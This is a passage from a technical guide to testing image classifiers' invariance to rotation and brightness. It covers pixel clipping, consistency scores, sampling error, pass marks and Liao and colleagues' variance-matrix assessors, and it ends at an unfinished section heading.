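Adding a constant to every pixel value turns black into dark grey, so the picture looks hazy. Multiplying the values by a factor above 1 increases the difference between dark and middle tones, so it raises contrast along with brightness. A classifier could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other, and if a report gives only a percentage, the reader can't tell which one the tester ran. Liao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in one place by giving the range for their brightness experiments both as -30 to 30 percent and as multiplication by 0.7 to 1.3.

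A pixel cannot store a value above 255, so software clips anything higher to 255. Clipping starts at an original value of 192 when adding 25 percent of the maximum and at 204 when multiplying by 1.25. All brighter values become identical, so the detail among them is lost.

A small increase in the brightness factor can erase an object's outline. Suppose a white mug in the office-building app has a pixel value of 235 and the table behind it has a value of 190. Multiplying by 1.3 puts the mug at the maximum of 255 and the table at 247, so the two are still just distinguishable. Multiplying by 1.35 instead puts both at 255, and the mug's outline disappears because there is no longer any difference between them.

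Clipping can also change colours. Multiplying an orange pixel's red, green and blue values of 240, 160 and 80 by 1.25 gives 300, 200 and 100, but the software stores the red value as 255, the maximum, which makes the pixel yellower. Darkening by multiplication causes no clipping, although rounding merges some neighbouring values. A brightness curve may therefore fall more steeply on the bright side because clipping has removed detail.

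### Stored values and amounts of light

Pixel values are not proportional to light. Most image files follow a standard called sRGB, which assigns more of the 256 values to dark tones, where people notice small differences. To convert a stored value v above 10 into an amount of light L between 0 and 1, divide it by 255 to get c, and then compute:

L = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The conversion back is c = 1.055 × L^(1/2.4) − 0.055, except for the darkest tones. A stored value of 200 corresponds to 0.578 of the maximum light. Half of that is 0.289, which converts back to a stored value of about 146. Halving the stored value to 100 would therefore simulate losing much more than half the light.

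Multiplying stored pixel values also exaggerates an increase in light. With 25 percent more light, a middle grey of 128 becomes about 142, but multiplying the stored value by 1.25 gives 160, equivalent to about 63 percent more light. Adding 64 to every pixel does not match any single change in lighting, because it is equivalent to 6.5 times as much light for a dark pixel at 40 and about 2.4 times for a pixel at 128.

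If the brightness range comes from measured lighting, such as in the app's darkest corridor, the tester should convert the pixel values to linear light intensities, multiply them, and convert them back. This still omits a real camera's exposure adjustments and sensor noise. If the aim is to compare models or match published results, multiplying the stored values directly is acceptable as long as the tester discloses it in the report.

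The curve affects rotation too, because interpolation normally averages stored values. A fine pattern of black and white lines averages to a stored value of about 128, which represents 22 percent of the maximum light. A camera that blurred the same lines would record half the maximum light, stored as about 188. Rotating the pattern on a computer therefore darkens it as well as blurring it.

### Control images and checks

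Rotating an image and then rotating it back shows how much of the damage comes from interpolation. The tester turns the image by 10 degrees, turns the result by -10 degrees, and gives the classifier this upright but blurred copy. *Improving digital signal interpolation* (2011) uses the same idea to compare interpolation methods on a test pattern of eight lines radiating from the centre. The test uses an angle of about 16.3 degrees, whose sine is exactly 7/25, and a zoom factor of 4/5, so that rounding adds no error and any difference from the original pattern must come from interpolation.

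Suppose the app's classifier keeps its prediction for 93 percent of images rotated by 10 degrees, and for 97 percent of control images rotated by 10 degrees and then back. Interpolation then probably explains at most 3 of the 7 percentage points lost, because the control images were interpolated twice and the rotated images only once. Both sets need the same crop, or missing corners will affect the comparison.

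*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) describes a more exact control, called pseudo-rotation, which changes the fine detail of an image as a rotation would but leaves the image upright. It therefore blurs the image only once, but it requires more complicated software. According to the same paper, rotating a grid of pixels is inherently ambiguous, so even careful software cannot produce a perfect result.

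For brightness, the tester should count the pixels clipped at each setting, excluding those already at 0 or 255 in the original. Brightening by 25 percent may clip no pixels in a photograph of a dark corridor but most of the pixels showing a white table. If the failures are concentrated in images with many clipped pixels, lost detail is the more likely cause. The tester can confirm this by multiplying the pixel values by 1.25 and then dividing them by 1.25. This restores nearly every value below 204, but a pixel at 230 goes to 255 and returns as 204. A classifier that fails on the restored image is reacting to the detail lost in the bright areas.

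The last check is of preprocessing, the calculations a program performs on an image before passing it to the network. Some programs subtract the image's own average from every pixel. Gandikota and colleagues give this as an example of built-in invariance, because adding a constant to every pixel raises the average by the same amount, which the subtraction then removes. If the program also divides by the image's own standard deviation, a measure of contrast, it cancels multiplication by a constant as well. The network then receives the same numbers at every brightness setting, apart from rounding and clipping. Subtracting a fixed average taken from the training set is more common and cancels neither change.

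The tester can print the numbers that reach the network for an original image and its brightened copy. If the numbers match, the perfect score accurately describes the complete program but is not evidence about the network inside it.

The tester also has to brighten the image before preprocessing. Some of the networks that Liao and colleagues tested take pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1, and others take values between -0.5 and 0.5. On the second scale, a stored value of 40 becomes -0.343. Multiplying that by 1.25 gives -0.429, which corresponds to a stored value of 18 instead of the intended 50, so dark areas of the image get darker.

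## Scoring how consistent the predictions are

After running the classifier on every copy, the tester has a table of predictions with one row per image and one column per setting. With 300 photographs and the 31 angles of the office-building app, the table holds 9,300 predictions. A summary score reduces them to one number, which can vary widely with the formula used. The small example below scores 25, 50, 60 or 81 percent, depending on the formula.

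### Four images at five angles

Suppose a tester rotates four pictures by -30, -15, 15 and 30 degrees and also keeps the originals. The classifier gives these predictions:

| Image and correct label | -30 | -15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| B, ship | truck | ship | ship | ship | truck |
| C, deer | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse |
| D, frog | frog | frog | frog | bird | frog |
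| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement with the prediction at 0 | 75% | 100% | | 75% | 75% |

In the formulas, m is the number of images and n is the number of settings, including zero, so m = 4 and n = 5. Each of the following quantities equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- c(i, j): the prediction for image i at setting j is correct.
- a(i, j): the prediction for image i at setting j matches the prediction for the original.
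- f(i, j): the prediction for image i at setting j differs from the prediction at the setting just before it.

The sign Σ means adding the values, and Π means multiplying them. A product of ones and zeros is 1 only if every value is 1.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at setting j | Σᵢ c(i, j) / m | How often is the model right at this angle? | 50 to 75% |
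| Mean accuracy | Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) / (m × n) | How often is it right over the whole range? | 60% |
| Agreement with the original | Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j) / (m × (n − 1)), leaving out zero | How often does a changed copy keep its prediction? | 81% |
| Agreement at every setting | Σᵢ Πⱼ a(i, j) / m | For how many images does the prediction never change? | 50% |
| Robust accuracy | Σᵢ Πⱼ c(i, j) / m | For how many images is it always right? | 25% |
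| Flip rate | Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i, j) / (m × (n − 1)), from the second setting on | How often does one step change the prediction? | 25% |

Of the 20 predictions, 12 are correct, so the mean accuracy is 60%. Of the 16 predictions for rotated copies, 13 match the prediction for the original image. The prediction never changes for A or C, but it is always wrong for C. It changes in 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring settings, twice for B and twice for D.

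The agreement score leaves out the zero setting because the prediction for each original image always matches itself. Including it would raise the example's score from 81 to 85 percent without any change in the model.

### Choosing between accuracy and agreement

Accuracy at each tilt shows how often users would get the right answer. It can stay the same while individual predictions change, because new errors on some images may replace old errors on others. In the example, accuracy is 50 percent at both 15 and 30 degrees, yet half of the predictions change between these angles because B goes from right to wrong and D goes from wrong to right.

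Mean accuracy gives every setting the same weight, although steep tilts may be rare in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness as an average weighted by how often each change occurs in the real world. If 80 percent of photographs were level and 5 percent fell at each of the other four angles, the weighted mean accuracy in the example would be 71 percent, compared with 60 percent unweighted.

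Mean accuracy also mixes the effect of the change with how well the model classifies images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C and used it to compare ResNet-50 with AlexNet, an older network. Averaged over 15 types of change, ResNet-50's error rate was 76.7 percent of AlexNet's. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on unaltered photographs. When they subtracted those errors, ResNet-50's increase in errors was 105 percent of AlexNet's, so the changes reduced the two networks' accuracy by about the same amount.

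Agreement with the original prediction can be measured without labels, but it counts a correction as a failure. If turning image C by 15 degrees had led the classifier to recognise the deer, accuracy would have risen and agreement would have fallen. Hu and colleagues show the difference with three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet50 was right about one of the three originals and two of the six copies, so brightening did not lower its accuracy. But one of the six predictions changed, while none changed for the three least brightened copies. The model therefore met the accuracy requirement but not the consistency requirement.

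Agreement at every setting and robust accuracy are stricter, because a single changed or wrong prediction counts as much as thirty. Adding settings can only lower either score or leave it unchanged, so results from 5 angles are not comparable with results from 31. Liao and colleagues use agreement at every setting as their baseline and mention averaging over settings as an alternative.

The two strict scores are most useful together. Agreement at every setting equals robust accuracy plus the share of images that keep the same wrong label throughout. In the example, agreement is 50 percent and robust accuracy is 25 percent, and image C accounts for the difference.

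### Changes between neighbouring settings

The flip rate measures how often the prediction changes as the image changes gradually, which matters for video or for a phone that moves in the user's hand. Suppose the office-building app's classifier changes its prediction for a mug at 12 degrees and keeps the new one up to 30 degrees. With steps of 2 degrees, 10 of the 30 rotated copies disagree with the original, so agreement is 67 percent. The prediction flips only once, so the flip rate is 3 percent. If the 10 disagreements were instead scattered singly through the range, agreement would still be 67 percent, but there could be 20 flips and a flip rate of 67 percent.

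Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to measure how consistent a classifier's predictions are when an image changes slightly. For each ImageNet photograph and each of ten types of change, including rotation and brightness, they made a sequence of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the one before. They counted how often the prediction changed between neighbouring frames. Frames with random noise have no natural order, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each one with the first, clean frame instead.

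They call the share of steps in which a classifier's prediction changes its "flip probability", and that share divided by AlexNet's its "flip rate". A higher flip rate does not always mean that predictions change more often. ResNet-50's flip rate was 52 percent for rotation and 62 percent for brightness, but AlexNet's flip probability was 13.10 percent for rotation and only 4.89 percent for brightness. ResNet-50's flip probability was therefore about 6.8 percent for rotation and 3.0 percent for brightness. Over 30 steps of rotation, 6.8 percent amounts to about two changes of prediction per photograph.

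The flip rate depends on the step size, so a report has to give both. A prediction that changes once across the range has a flip rate of 25 percent with 5 settings and 3 percent with 31 settings.

When a product shows users several suggestions, their order matters too. Hendrycks and Dietterich also score how far the model's top five predictions move in rank between frames. Swapping the first and second predictions adds 2 to this score, and replacing the fifth with the sixth adds 1.

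### Scores that use confidence

All the scores so far use only the predicted label, so a confident prediction counts the same as a near tie. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, propose a score called Effective Invariance that takes confidence into account. If p is the model's confidence for the original image and p′ its confidence for the changed copy, then:

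EI = √(p × p′) if the two predicted labels are the same

EI = 0 if they differ

They average this over all test images for each angle, then over the angles. They use only rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees to avoid interpolation.

Suppose the classifier's confidence in the four-image example is 0.9 for A and C and 0.7 for D at every angle. For B, it is 0.8 at 0 degrees and 0.5 at -15 and 15 degrees. Effective Invariance is then 0.90 for A, 0.32 for B, 0.90 for C and 0.53 for D, averaging 0.66. The score cannot exceed the plain agreement rate, which is 0.81 here, and the difference between the two comes entirely from the classifier's confidence.

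Testers can also compare the model's scores for all classes, using a measure such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of scores are identical. Deng and colleagues argue that such measures can rank models in the wrong order. In one of their examples, the predicted label stays the same in two cases, with high confidence in the first and low confidence in the second. Effective Invariance is 0.630 for the first and 0.112 for the second, but the divergence is 0.076 for the first and 0.019 for the second, which makes the less confident model look more invariant. The divergence can also stay small when the label changes, for example when two nearly tied classes swap places.

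Whether low confidence should count against invariance is debatable. A model that gives identical class scores for the original and the rotated copy is perfectly invariant by definition, but if its top score is 0.4, its Effective Invariance is only 0.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich left confidence out of their scores because models differ in calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches how often they are right. Some of the 150 models that Deng and colleagues tested were trained in a way that discourages very high confidence, which lowers Effective Invariance even if no prediction changes.

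The main argument for the score is that it correlates strongly with accuracy, including accuracy on other kinds of images. Testers who report it for this reason should also report the plain agreement rate, so that readers can see how much of a difference between models comes from confidence.

### Why a consistent model can be consistently wrong

Image C gets the same wrong prediction at every angle, possibly because the classifier has learned to associate grassy backgrounds with horses. Rotating a picture of a deer in a field also rotates the grass, so the misleading cue remains and the classifier predicts "horse" each time. Effective Invariance does not detect this kind of error, and in the example C contributes as much to the average as A.

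A prediction's stability is some evidence that it is correct. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) compared a classifier's scores for an image with its scores for altered copies, including mirrored, blurred and higher-contrast versions. The scores tended to fluctuate more when the original prediction was wrong, even for some images on which the classifier had been almost certain. They trained a second program to detect errors from these fluctuations, and it outperformed earlier methods. Instability can therefore help identify likely errors, but measuring it does not replace checking predictions against correct labels.

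A model's predictions for original and altered images can also match largely by chance when it predicts one class most of the time. Suppose a lamp classifier predicts "unlit" for 90 percent of originals and 90 percent of brightened copies. Even if the two sets of predictions were unrelated, they would match for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of images, so an agreement rate of 85 percent would be very little evidence that the classifier is invariant to brightness.

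Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for this in their early tests of single units. They divided how often a unit responded to changed copies by how often it responded to images in general, according to Quiroga and colleagues, so a unit that responded to everything would score only 1. For a whole classifier, the tester can calculate the chance rate in the same way as for the lamps and report it with the agreement rate. The correction matters most when there are few classes.

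### How many images a score needs

A score from a finite set of images varies with the images in it. The standard error describes the typical size of this variation. For a share p measured on m independent images, it is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / m)

At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 7 points with 30 images and about 2 points with 300. An approximate 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 66 to 94 percent with 30 images and from 75 to 85 percent with 300. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

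The formula is unreliable for small samples and for scores near 100 percent. If all 30 predictions are right, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on language model tests, warns against using this type of interval with fewer than a few hundred test items. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from about 89 to 100 percent for the same 30 predictions.

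#### Copies of one image

Rotated copies do not add as much information as new photographs, because a classifier that fails on a blurry photograph at 10 degrees will probably also fail on it at 12 degrees. If a tester with 300 photographs at 31 angles uses 9,300 as the sample size, the standard error comes out at 0.4 points, which is too small.

Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale. If all the answers in a group rise and fall together, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, every answer counts in full. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the cost, where k is the size of each group and r is the correlation within groups:

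design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × r

With 31 copies per photograph and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 16. The 9,300 predictions are therefore equivalent to about 580 independent ones, and the standard error for a mean accuracy of 80 percent is about 1.7 percentage points.

Testers can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole images, a form of the method known as the bootstrap:

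1. Draw 300 photographs at random from the 300 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 31 predictions for each photograph drawn, and compute the score.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the 2,000 scores.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way. The method works for every score in the table above. If the test set has several photographs of the same mug, or frames from the same video, the tester should resample them as one group too.

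#### Comparing two models

Two models should be tested on the same images, because some images are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. Suppose one model scores 80 percent and another 75 percent. If each is tested on a separate set of 300 images, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. If both are tested on the same 300 images, and only the first is right on 20 of them and only the second on 5, the gap is still 5 points, but its standard error is 1.6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

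*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point with a test of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. In a paired bootstrap comparison, the tester scores both models on the same resampled images each time and records the difference.

### Critical angles that disappeared

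Small samples are especially misleading when a tester looks for the angle at which a model starts to fail. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, report such a mistake in an earlier version of their experiment. Their inputs were 3D point sets rather than photographs, with each object's shape described by 1,024 points. They rotated each object through a full circle in 10-degree steps about four axes, and compared ordinary classifiers trained on widely rotated objects with RIConv++, which has built-in rotation invariance.

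Thirty test objects were too few to reliably locate the angle at which the ordinary classifiers' deficit began. Each object is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the standard error at a single angle was between 3 and 8 points. A search for the first lasting gap in such a noisy curve will usually find one somewhere. The deficit appeared to begin at an angle between 10 and 110 degrees, depending on the axis, but there was no lasting deficit for rotations about the vertical axis.

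Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test with 300 objects, which reduced the standard error to between 1.5 and 2.4 points, and the critical angles disappeared. PointNet++, one of the ordinary classifiers, was 10.3 points behind RIConv++ without rotation, and its deficit stayed between 6.7 and 13.3 points at every angle on every axis. The researchers withdrew their earlier interpretation and explained the correction in the paper because readers would naturally look for critical angles in the graph. The angles would not apply to photographs anyway, but the same sampling error affects any test with 30 images.

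Testing on more objects does not remove the variation between training runs. Chowdhury and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points. On a separate test with altered point sets, RIConv++ beat PointNet++ by 2.2 points in the first round, then trailed by 0.5 in the second and 2.3 in the third. A developer checking one finished classifier can ignore this variation, but anyone claiming that one network design is more invariant than another has to train each design several times.

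### Setting the pass mark and reporting the result

The tester should choose the score and the pass mark before running the test. Otherwise the developer of the four-image classifier could report 81 percent agreement, and a critic could report 25 percent robust accuracy, from the same 20 predictions.

A pass mark also needs a rule for sampling error. Hu and colleagues estimate how much accuracy a model loses on the changed images, add 1.645 standard errors, and pass the model only if the total is zero or less. Under random noise, ResNet50 lost an estimated 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, so it failed with a total of 1.45. A model with an estimated loss of zero would also have failed, because passing requires accuracy on the noisy images to be higher by at least 1.645 standard errors.

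A more practical rule allows a small loss, fixed beforehand. ResNet50 would have passed if the limit had been 2 points. Similarly, Chowdhury and colleagues accept that two models perform equally well only if the whole 90 percent interval for the difference lies within 2 points of zero. They don't rely on the absence of a significant difference, since that may only mean that the sample was small.

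The pass mark affects how many images the tester needs. The office-building app's developer requires 97 percent consistency at every setting. If 98 percent of predictions agree at some angle, subtracting 1.645 standard errors leaves 96.7 percent with 300 photographs and 97.3 percent with 1,000, so only the larger test shows that the classifier meets the mark. A model whose true rate is 98 percent could still fail by chance. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing at one angle, the developer needs between 1,200 and 1,600 photographs, depending on the approximation. The same chance of passing at all 30 rotated settings requires more.

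Other people can repeat a test only if the report describes the changes in full. Engstrom and colleagues provide a good model in their study of rotations and shifts. They give the limits of 30 degrees and about 10 percent of the image's width, the 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, the black filling, the interpolation method, the image sizes and the networks. A complete report for the office-building app might contain the following, again with invented figures:

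| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 2.1, with 224-pixel inputs; training included rotations of up to 10 degrees |
| Test images | 3,000 photographs from pilot users, no object shown twice; arrow signs and balls excluded |
| Rotation | -30 to 30 degrees in steps of 2, with bilinear interpolation and the same central crop for every copy |
| Scores | Accuracy and agreement with the original at each angle, and robust accuracy over all 31 angles |
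| Sampling error | 95 percent intervals from 2,000 resamples of whole photographs |
| Pass mark | At every rotated setting, agreement minus 1.645 standard errors must be at least 97 percent; set on 3 March, before the first run on 10 March |
| Results | Scores for every angle, including accuracy at zero, and a file with all 93,000 predictions |

The entry on training matters because a model may do well only on the changes it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the benchmark's changes and ask them to state whether they did. Readers can compute any other score from the file of predictions.

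## Reading the pattern across the whole range

Two classifiers that respond very differently to rotation can both score 80 percent for agreement. Suppose a tester rotates images from -15 to 15 degrees in steps of 1. One classifier keeps every prediction up to 12 degrees on either side and changes every prediction beyond that, so its predictions match those for the unrotated images at 24 of the 30 rotated settings. Another changes a fifth of its predictions at every rotated setting. A developer who can keep the camera within 10 degrees of level should choose the first classifier, but can't tell that from the scores alone.

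A graph of agreement by angle would show this difference. A variance matrix contains more detail because it compares every setting with every other, not only with zero. Testers can also make one for the network's internal responses.

### Building a variance matrix

Liao and colleagues build the matrix as follows:

1. Choose a place in the network. They used the final confidence scores and the outputs of the last two convolutional layers.
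2. Reduce the response at that place to one number per image and setting, either the highest value or the mean.
3. Take two settings and subtract one number from the other for each image.
4. Square the differences, average them over all test images and take the square root. The result is the root mean square difference for that pair of settings.
5. Repeat for every pair.

If rᵢ(xₖ) is the response to image k at setting i, and there are m images, the value for settings i and j is:

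δ(i, j) = √( Σₖ (rᵢ(xₖ) − rⱼ(xₖ))² / m )

With 31 settings, the matrix has 961 cells. The 31 cells that compare a setting with itself equal zero, and the other 930 hold 465 different pairs, each appearing twice.

For a small example, take two photographs and three angles. These are the classifier's highest confidence scores:

| Photograph | -15 | 0 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
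| Chair | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Between 0 and 15 degrees, the confidence changes by 0.1 for the mug and 0.5 for the chair. The value for this pair is √((0.01 + 0.25) / 2) = 0.36. A plain average would be 0.30, but squaring gives large changes more weight. The full matrix has the lowest setting at the bottom left, as in the heat maps that Liao and colleagues draw:

| | -15 | 0 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
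| **15** | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0 |
| **0** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.36 |
| **-15** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Turning the pictures by 15 degrees affects this classifier much more than turning them by -15 degrees. The value for -15 against 15 is lower than the value for 0 against 15, even though the angles are further apart, because the -15 degree turn lowers both confidence scores by 0.1 and so brings them closer to the scores at 15 degrees.

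The calculation does not depend on which class has the highest confidence. If the classifier labeled the chair a mug at 15 degrees, also with a confidence of 0.4, the matrix would be identical. A tester therefore still needs the agreement rate at each angle.

Low values in the matrix may also mean only that the classifier responds almost identically to every picture. Liao and colleagues show that if the responses have the same average and variance at both settings, δ² = 2 × variance × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the responses at the two settings. With a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.9, δ is about 0.09. At the same correlation, a smaller variance gives a smaller δ.

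### What the patterns may mean

Most of the patterns below come from Liao and colleagues. The explanations involving clipping, corners and blur follow from the side effects of editing stored images.

| Pattern | Possible meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Values grow smoothly away from the diagonal | The response changes more as the settings get further apart, as expected. Faster growth means less invariance. | Agreement at each setting |
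| Positive and negative settings look different | The model copes better with one direction, for example because brightening clips pixels and darkening does not. | The number of clipped pixels |
| Zero differs from both ends, but the ends resemble each other | Something that grows with the angle in both directions affects the model, such as filled corners. | The same test with a fixed crop |
| A bright cross runs through zero | The unrotated image is the only sharp one. | Images rotated and then rotated back |
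| Values jump at one setting | The model has a weakness there, the software made those images badly, or a few images produced extreme responses. | The images that changed most |

Extreme responses caused sudden jumps in one of the networks that Liao and colleagues tested. The matrix for its last convolutional layer looked jagged but became smooth when they removed a few test images. Networks with this problem classified all such images correctly, although with an average confidence of only about 0.23, so a jump inside a network can occur without a wrong answer.

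A matrix averages over images, so finding the cause of a jump requires looking at single images. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) presents a tool for this that plots a model's behaviour over the whole range of changes. The user can start with a plot for the entire dataset and then open a linked plot for a single image.

Small test sets also make a matrix look irregular. For one network without known faults, Liao and colleagues' measure of asymmetry between positive and negative angles fell from 0.074 with a tenth of the test images to 0.029 with all of them. Their measure of discontinuity fell from 1.52 to 1.26. A tester should repeat the test with more images before looking for the cause of a faint irregularity.

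### Changes inside a network with stable output

A network's inner activations can change while its output hardly does. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the values in the confidence matrix grew slowly with the rotation angle, but those for an inner convolutional layer grew quickly. The people who judged the networks for Liao and colleagues still considered it invariant.

Layers are difficult to compare because their responses have different scales. Quiroga and colleagues correct for this by dividing how much a unit's response varies between settings by how much it varies between images. A result below 1 means transforming an image changes the response less than switching to another image. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with increasingly wide ranges of transformations and found that invariance increased mostly in the fully connected layers near the output. The last convolutional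 layers occasionally gained some too. When they trained 30 copies of a network from different random starting weights, invariance varied very little between copies.

These results suggest that variation inside a network with stable output is normal, at least in small convolutional networks. This variation matters most to developers who want to reuse the inner layers for another task, and less to those who use only the predicted labels.

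### The study of 600 networks

Liao and colleagues trained 450 networks on CIFAR-10, using a version of VGG13, and 150 smaller networks on MNIST. They varied the range of augmentation and the length of training, from 1 to 2,000 passes through the data. They also gave some networks deliberate faults, such as wrong labels or test images mixed into the training set.

To show that similar scores can hide different behaviour, they picked twelve CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracy of about 66.5 percent over rotations from -15 to 15 degrees. The matrices of the twelve all looked different. Three professionals judged whether each network was invariant, and the majority vote was "invariant" for five and "variant" for seven. Six of the twelve are listed here:

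| Network | Rotations in training | Known problem | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 45 degrees | None | 88.0% | 68.0% | Invariant |
| 96 | Up to 90 degrees | None | 85.8% | 65.5% | Invariant |
| 12 | Up to 15 degrees | Only 3 passes through the data | 87.8% | 65.4% | Variant |
| 17 | Up to 10 degrees | None | 89.1% | 67.7% | Variant |
| 73 | Up to 5 degrees | Wrong labels | 91.5% | 67.5% | Variant |
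| 264 | None, only size changes | Test images in the training set | 93.5% | 66.3% | Variant |

The annotators each had at least seven years of experience. They saw the matrices, the training settings and graphs of training progress. Liao and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the annotators agreed. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was between 0.76 and 0.82 for the three pairs of annotators.

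Judging every new network by eye would be slow, so Liao and colleagues trained programs called assessors to predict the majority verdict. They made five matrices per network and calculated 16 features of each, including its average value, asymmetry and discontinuity, so each assessor received 80 numbers per network. The most successful assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For comparison, the team predicted the verdict by applying a threshold to the simple score, robust accuracy.

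Each of the four tasks used 150 networks. The brightness and scaling tests ran from -30 to 30 percent in steps of 2. The table shows how often each method matched the majority verdict on networks that it had not seen in training:

| Task | Random forest | Single decision tree | Linear regression | Threshold on the simple score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 84.7% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
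| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Scaling, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Rotation, MNIST | 87.7% | 82.9% | 68.3% | 83.3% |

For rotation on CIFAR-10, the random forest's lead of 14.6 percentage points amounts to about 22 of the 150 networks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On MNIST the lead is only 4.3 points, about six or seven networks, and could easily be due to chance. Liao and colleagues do not know whether the smaller lead comes from the network design, the digits or the training of the assessors.

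The random forest's lead over the threshold also shrank on all 450 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which the annotators had judged variant. The random forest matched 97.8 percent of their verdicts for rotation, against 92.2 percent for the threshold. For brightness the figures were 97.3 and 93.1 percent, and for size 99.0 and 92.8 percent.

### What the assessor's accuracy means

These figures measure the random forest's agreement with three annotators, not how well it predicts failures in use. The annotators had looked at the same matrices that the forest took as input, and their guidelines allowed them to call a network invariant only if its matrices had no large values, crosses or jagged patterns. The forest was therefore partly learning the annotators' rule.

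The guidelines also required that training cover the whole test range and that no fault cast doubt on the result. In the group of twelve, all five networks judged invariant had trained on rotations of at least 15 degrees. Only two of the seven judged variant had done so, network 12, which had very short training, and the network with the jagged matrix. Someone could have reached nearly all of these verdicts from the training records alone.

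The assessors did not receive the training records, so their success shows that the matrices contain information about how a network was trained. That could help a buyer without those records. But detecting how a network was trained is different from measuring how well it performs. Network 17 had higher accuracy and robust accuracy than network 96, yet the annotators judged 17 variant and 96 invariant. For a user whose pictures tilt by up to 15 degrees, network 17 looks like the better choice.

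The comparison with the threshold also favours the assessors, because the threshold used one number per network while the random forest used 80, 64 of them from the convolutional layers. It is unclear how well a random forest would do with only the accuracy at each of the 31 angles, which is much easier to collect. Linear regression used the same 80 numbers and did worse than the threshold on three of the four tasks, so having more numbers was not enough alone.

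A stronger test would check whether an assessor's verdict predicts errors on new photographs, taken at measured angles, better than the simple score does. Without such evidence, a developer should use the matrix to find problems worth investigating and base the pass mark on the predictions themselves.

### What later work adds

*Automated Invariance Testing for Machine Learning Models Using Sparse Linear Layers* proposes another way to make the matrix. For each angle, the tester trains a simple classifier on the network's final internal features and forces it to use only a few of them. The matrix shows how much these classifiers differ between angles. If the classifier for 15 degrees relies on different features from the one for 0 degrees, the network's features are not invariant. Liao's Oxford thesis describes the method in detail.

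In the thesis, two professionals also judged the 600 networks without the training records that the annotators had used. Their kappa was 0.195, little better than chance, when they looked only at a few random examples. It rose to 0.683 with the matrices and the simple classifiers, and to 0.708 when they also had a score comparing classifiers trained on single angles with one trained on all angles together.

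People can therefore reach similar verdicts from the matrices alone. But they can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement does not answer the objection about failures in use. The comparison with a few random examples is also weak, because a graph of accuracy by angle might have raised agreement too.

Liao says that the assessors need much wider validation across network designs and datasets, and suggests collecting networks trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet. Liao adds that plain accuracy, which the thesis uses to evaluate the assessors, is not ideal for that purpose. The thesis also extends the method to background changes, as does *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (2022).

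## Finding the worst setting or proving that none exists

A rotation test from -30 to 30 degrees in steps of 2 checks 31 angles and none between them. If a classifier misreads a photograph only between 12.3 and 12.8 degrees, the test misses the failure. A failing range half a degree wide, at a random position, has a one in four chance of containing a tested angle.

When a phone app misclassifies an image, the user will move the phone slightly and get another answer, but a camera that guides a landing aircraft has less room for error. For uses like the aircraft camera, the tester can search for the setting on which the model does worst, or try to prove mathematically that no setting in the range changes the prediction.

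### Failures at scattered settings

Engstrom and colleagues took 50 random ImageNet photographs and plotted the angles at which a classifier was wrong. The errors fell in separate ranges of angles, with correct predictions in between. A classifier that is correct at 10 and 14 degrees may therefore be wrong at 12, and testing only the two ends of the range can miss errors.

Brightness can behave in the same way. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues tested whole-number brightness changes from -100 to 100 on the 256-value scale. In an example with MobileNet, a small image classifier, they found no obvious pattern in the changes that altered the prediction. With blurring, however, nearly every strength above a certain point altered the prediction. A tester cannot assume that rotation or brightness will have such a threshold.

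### A search over 775 settings

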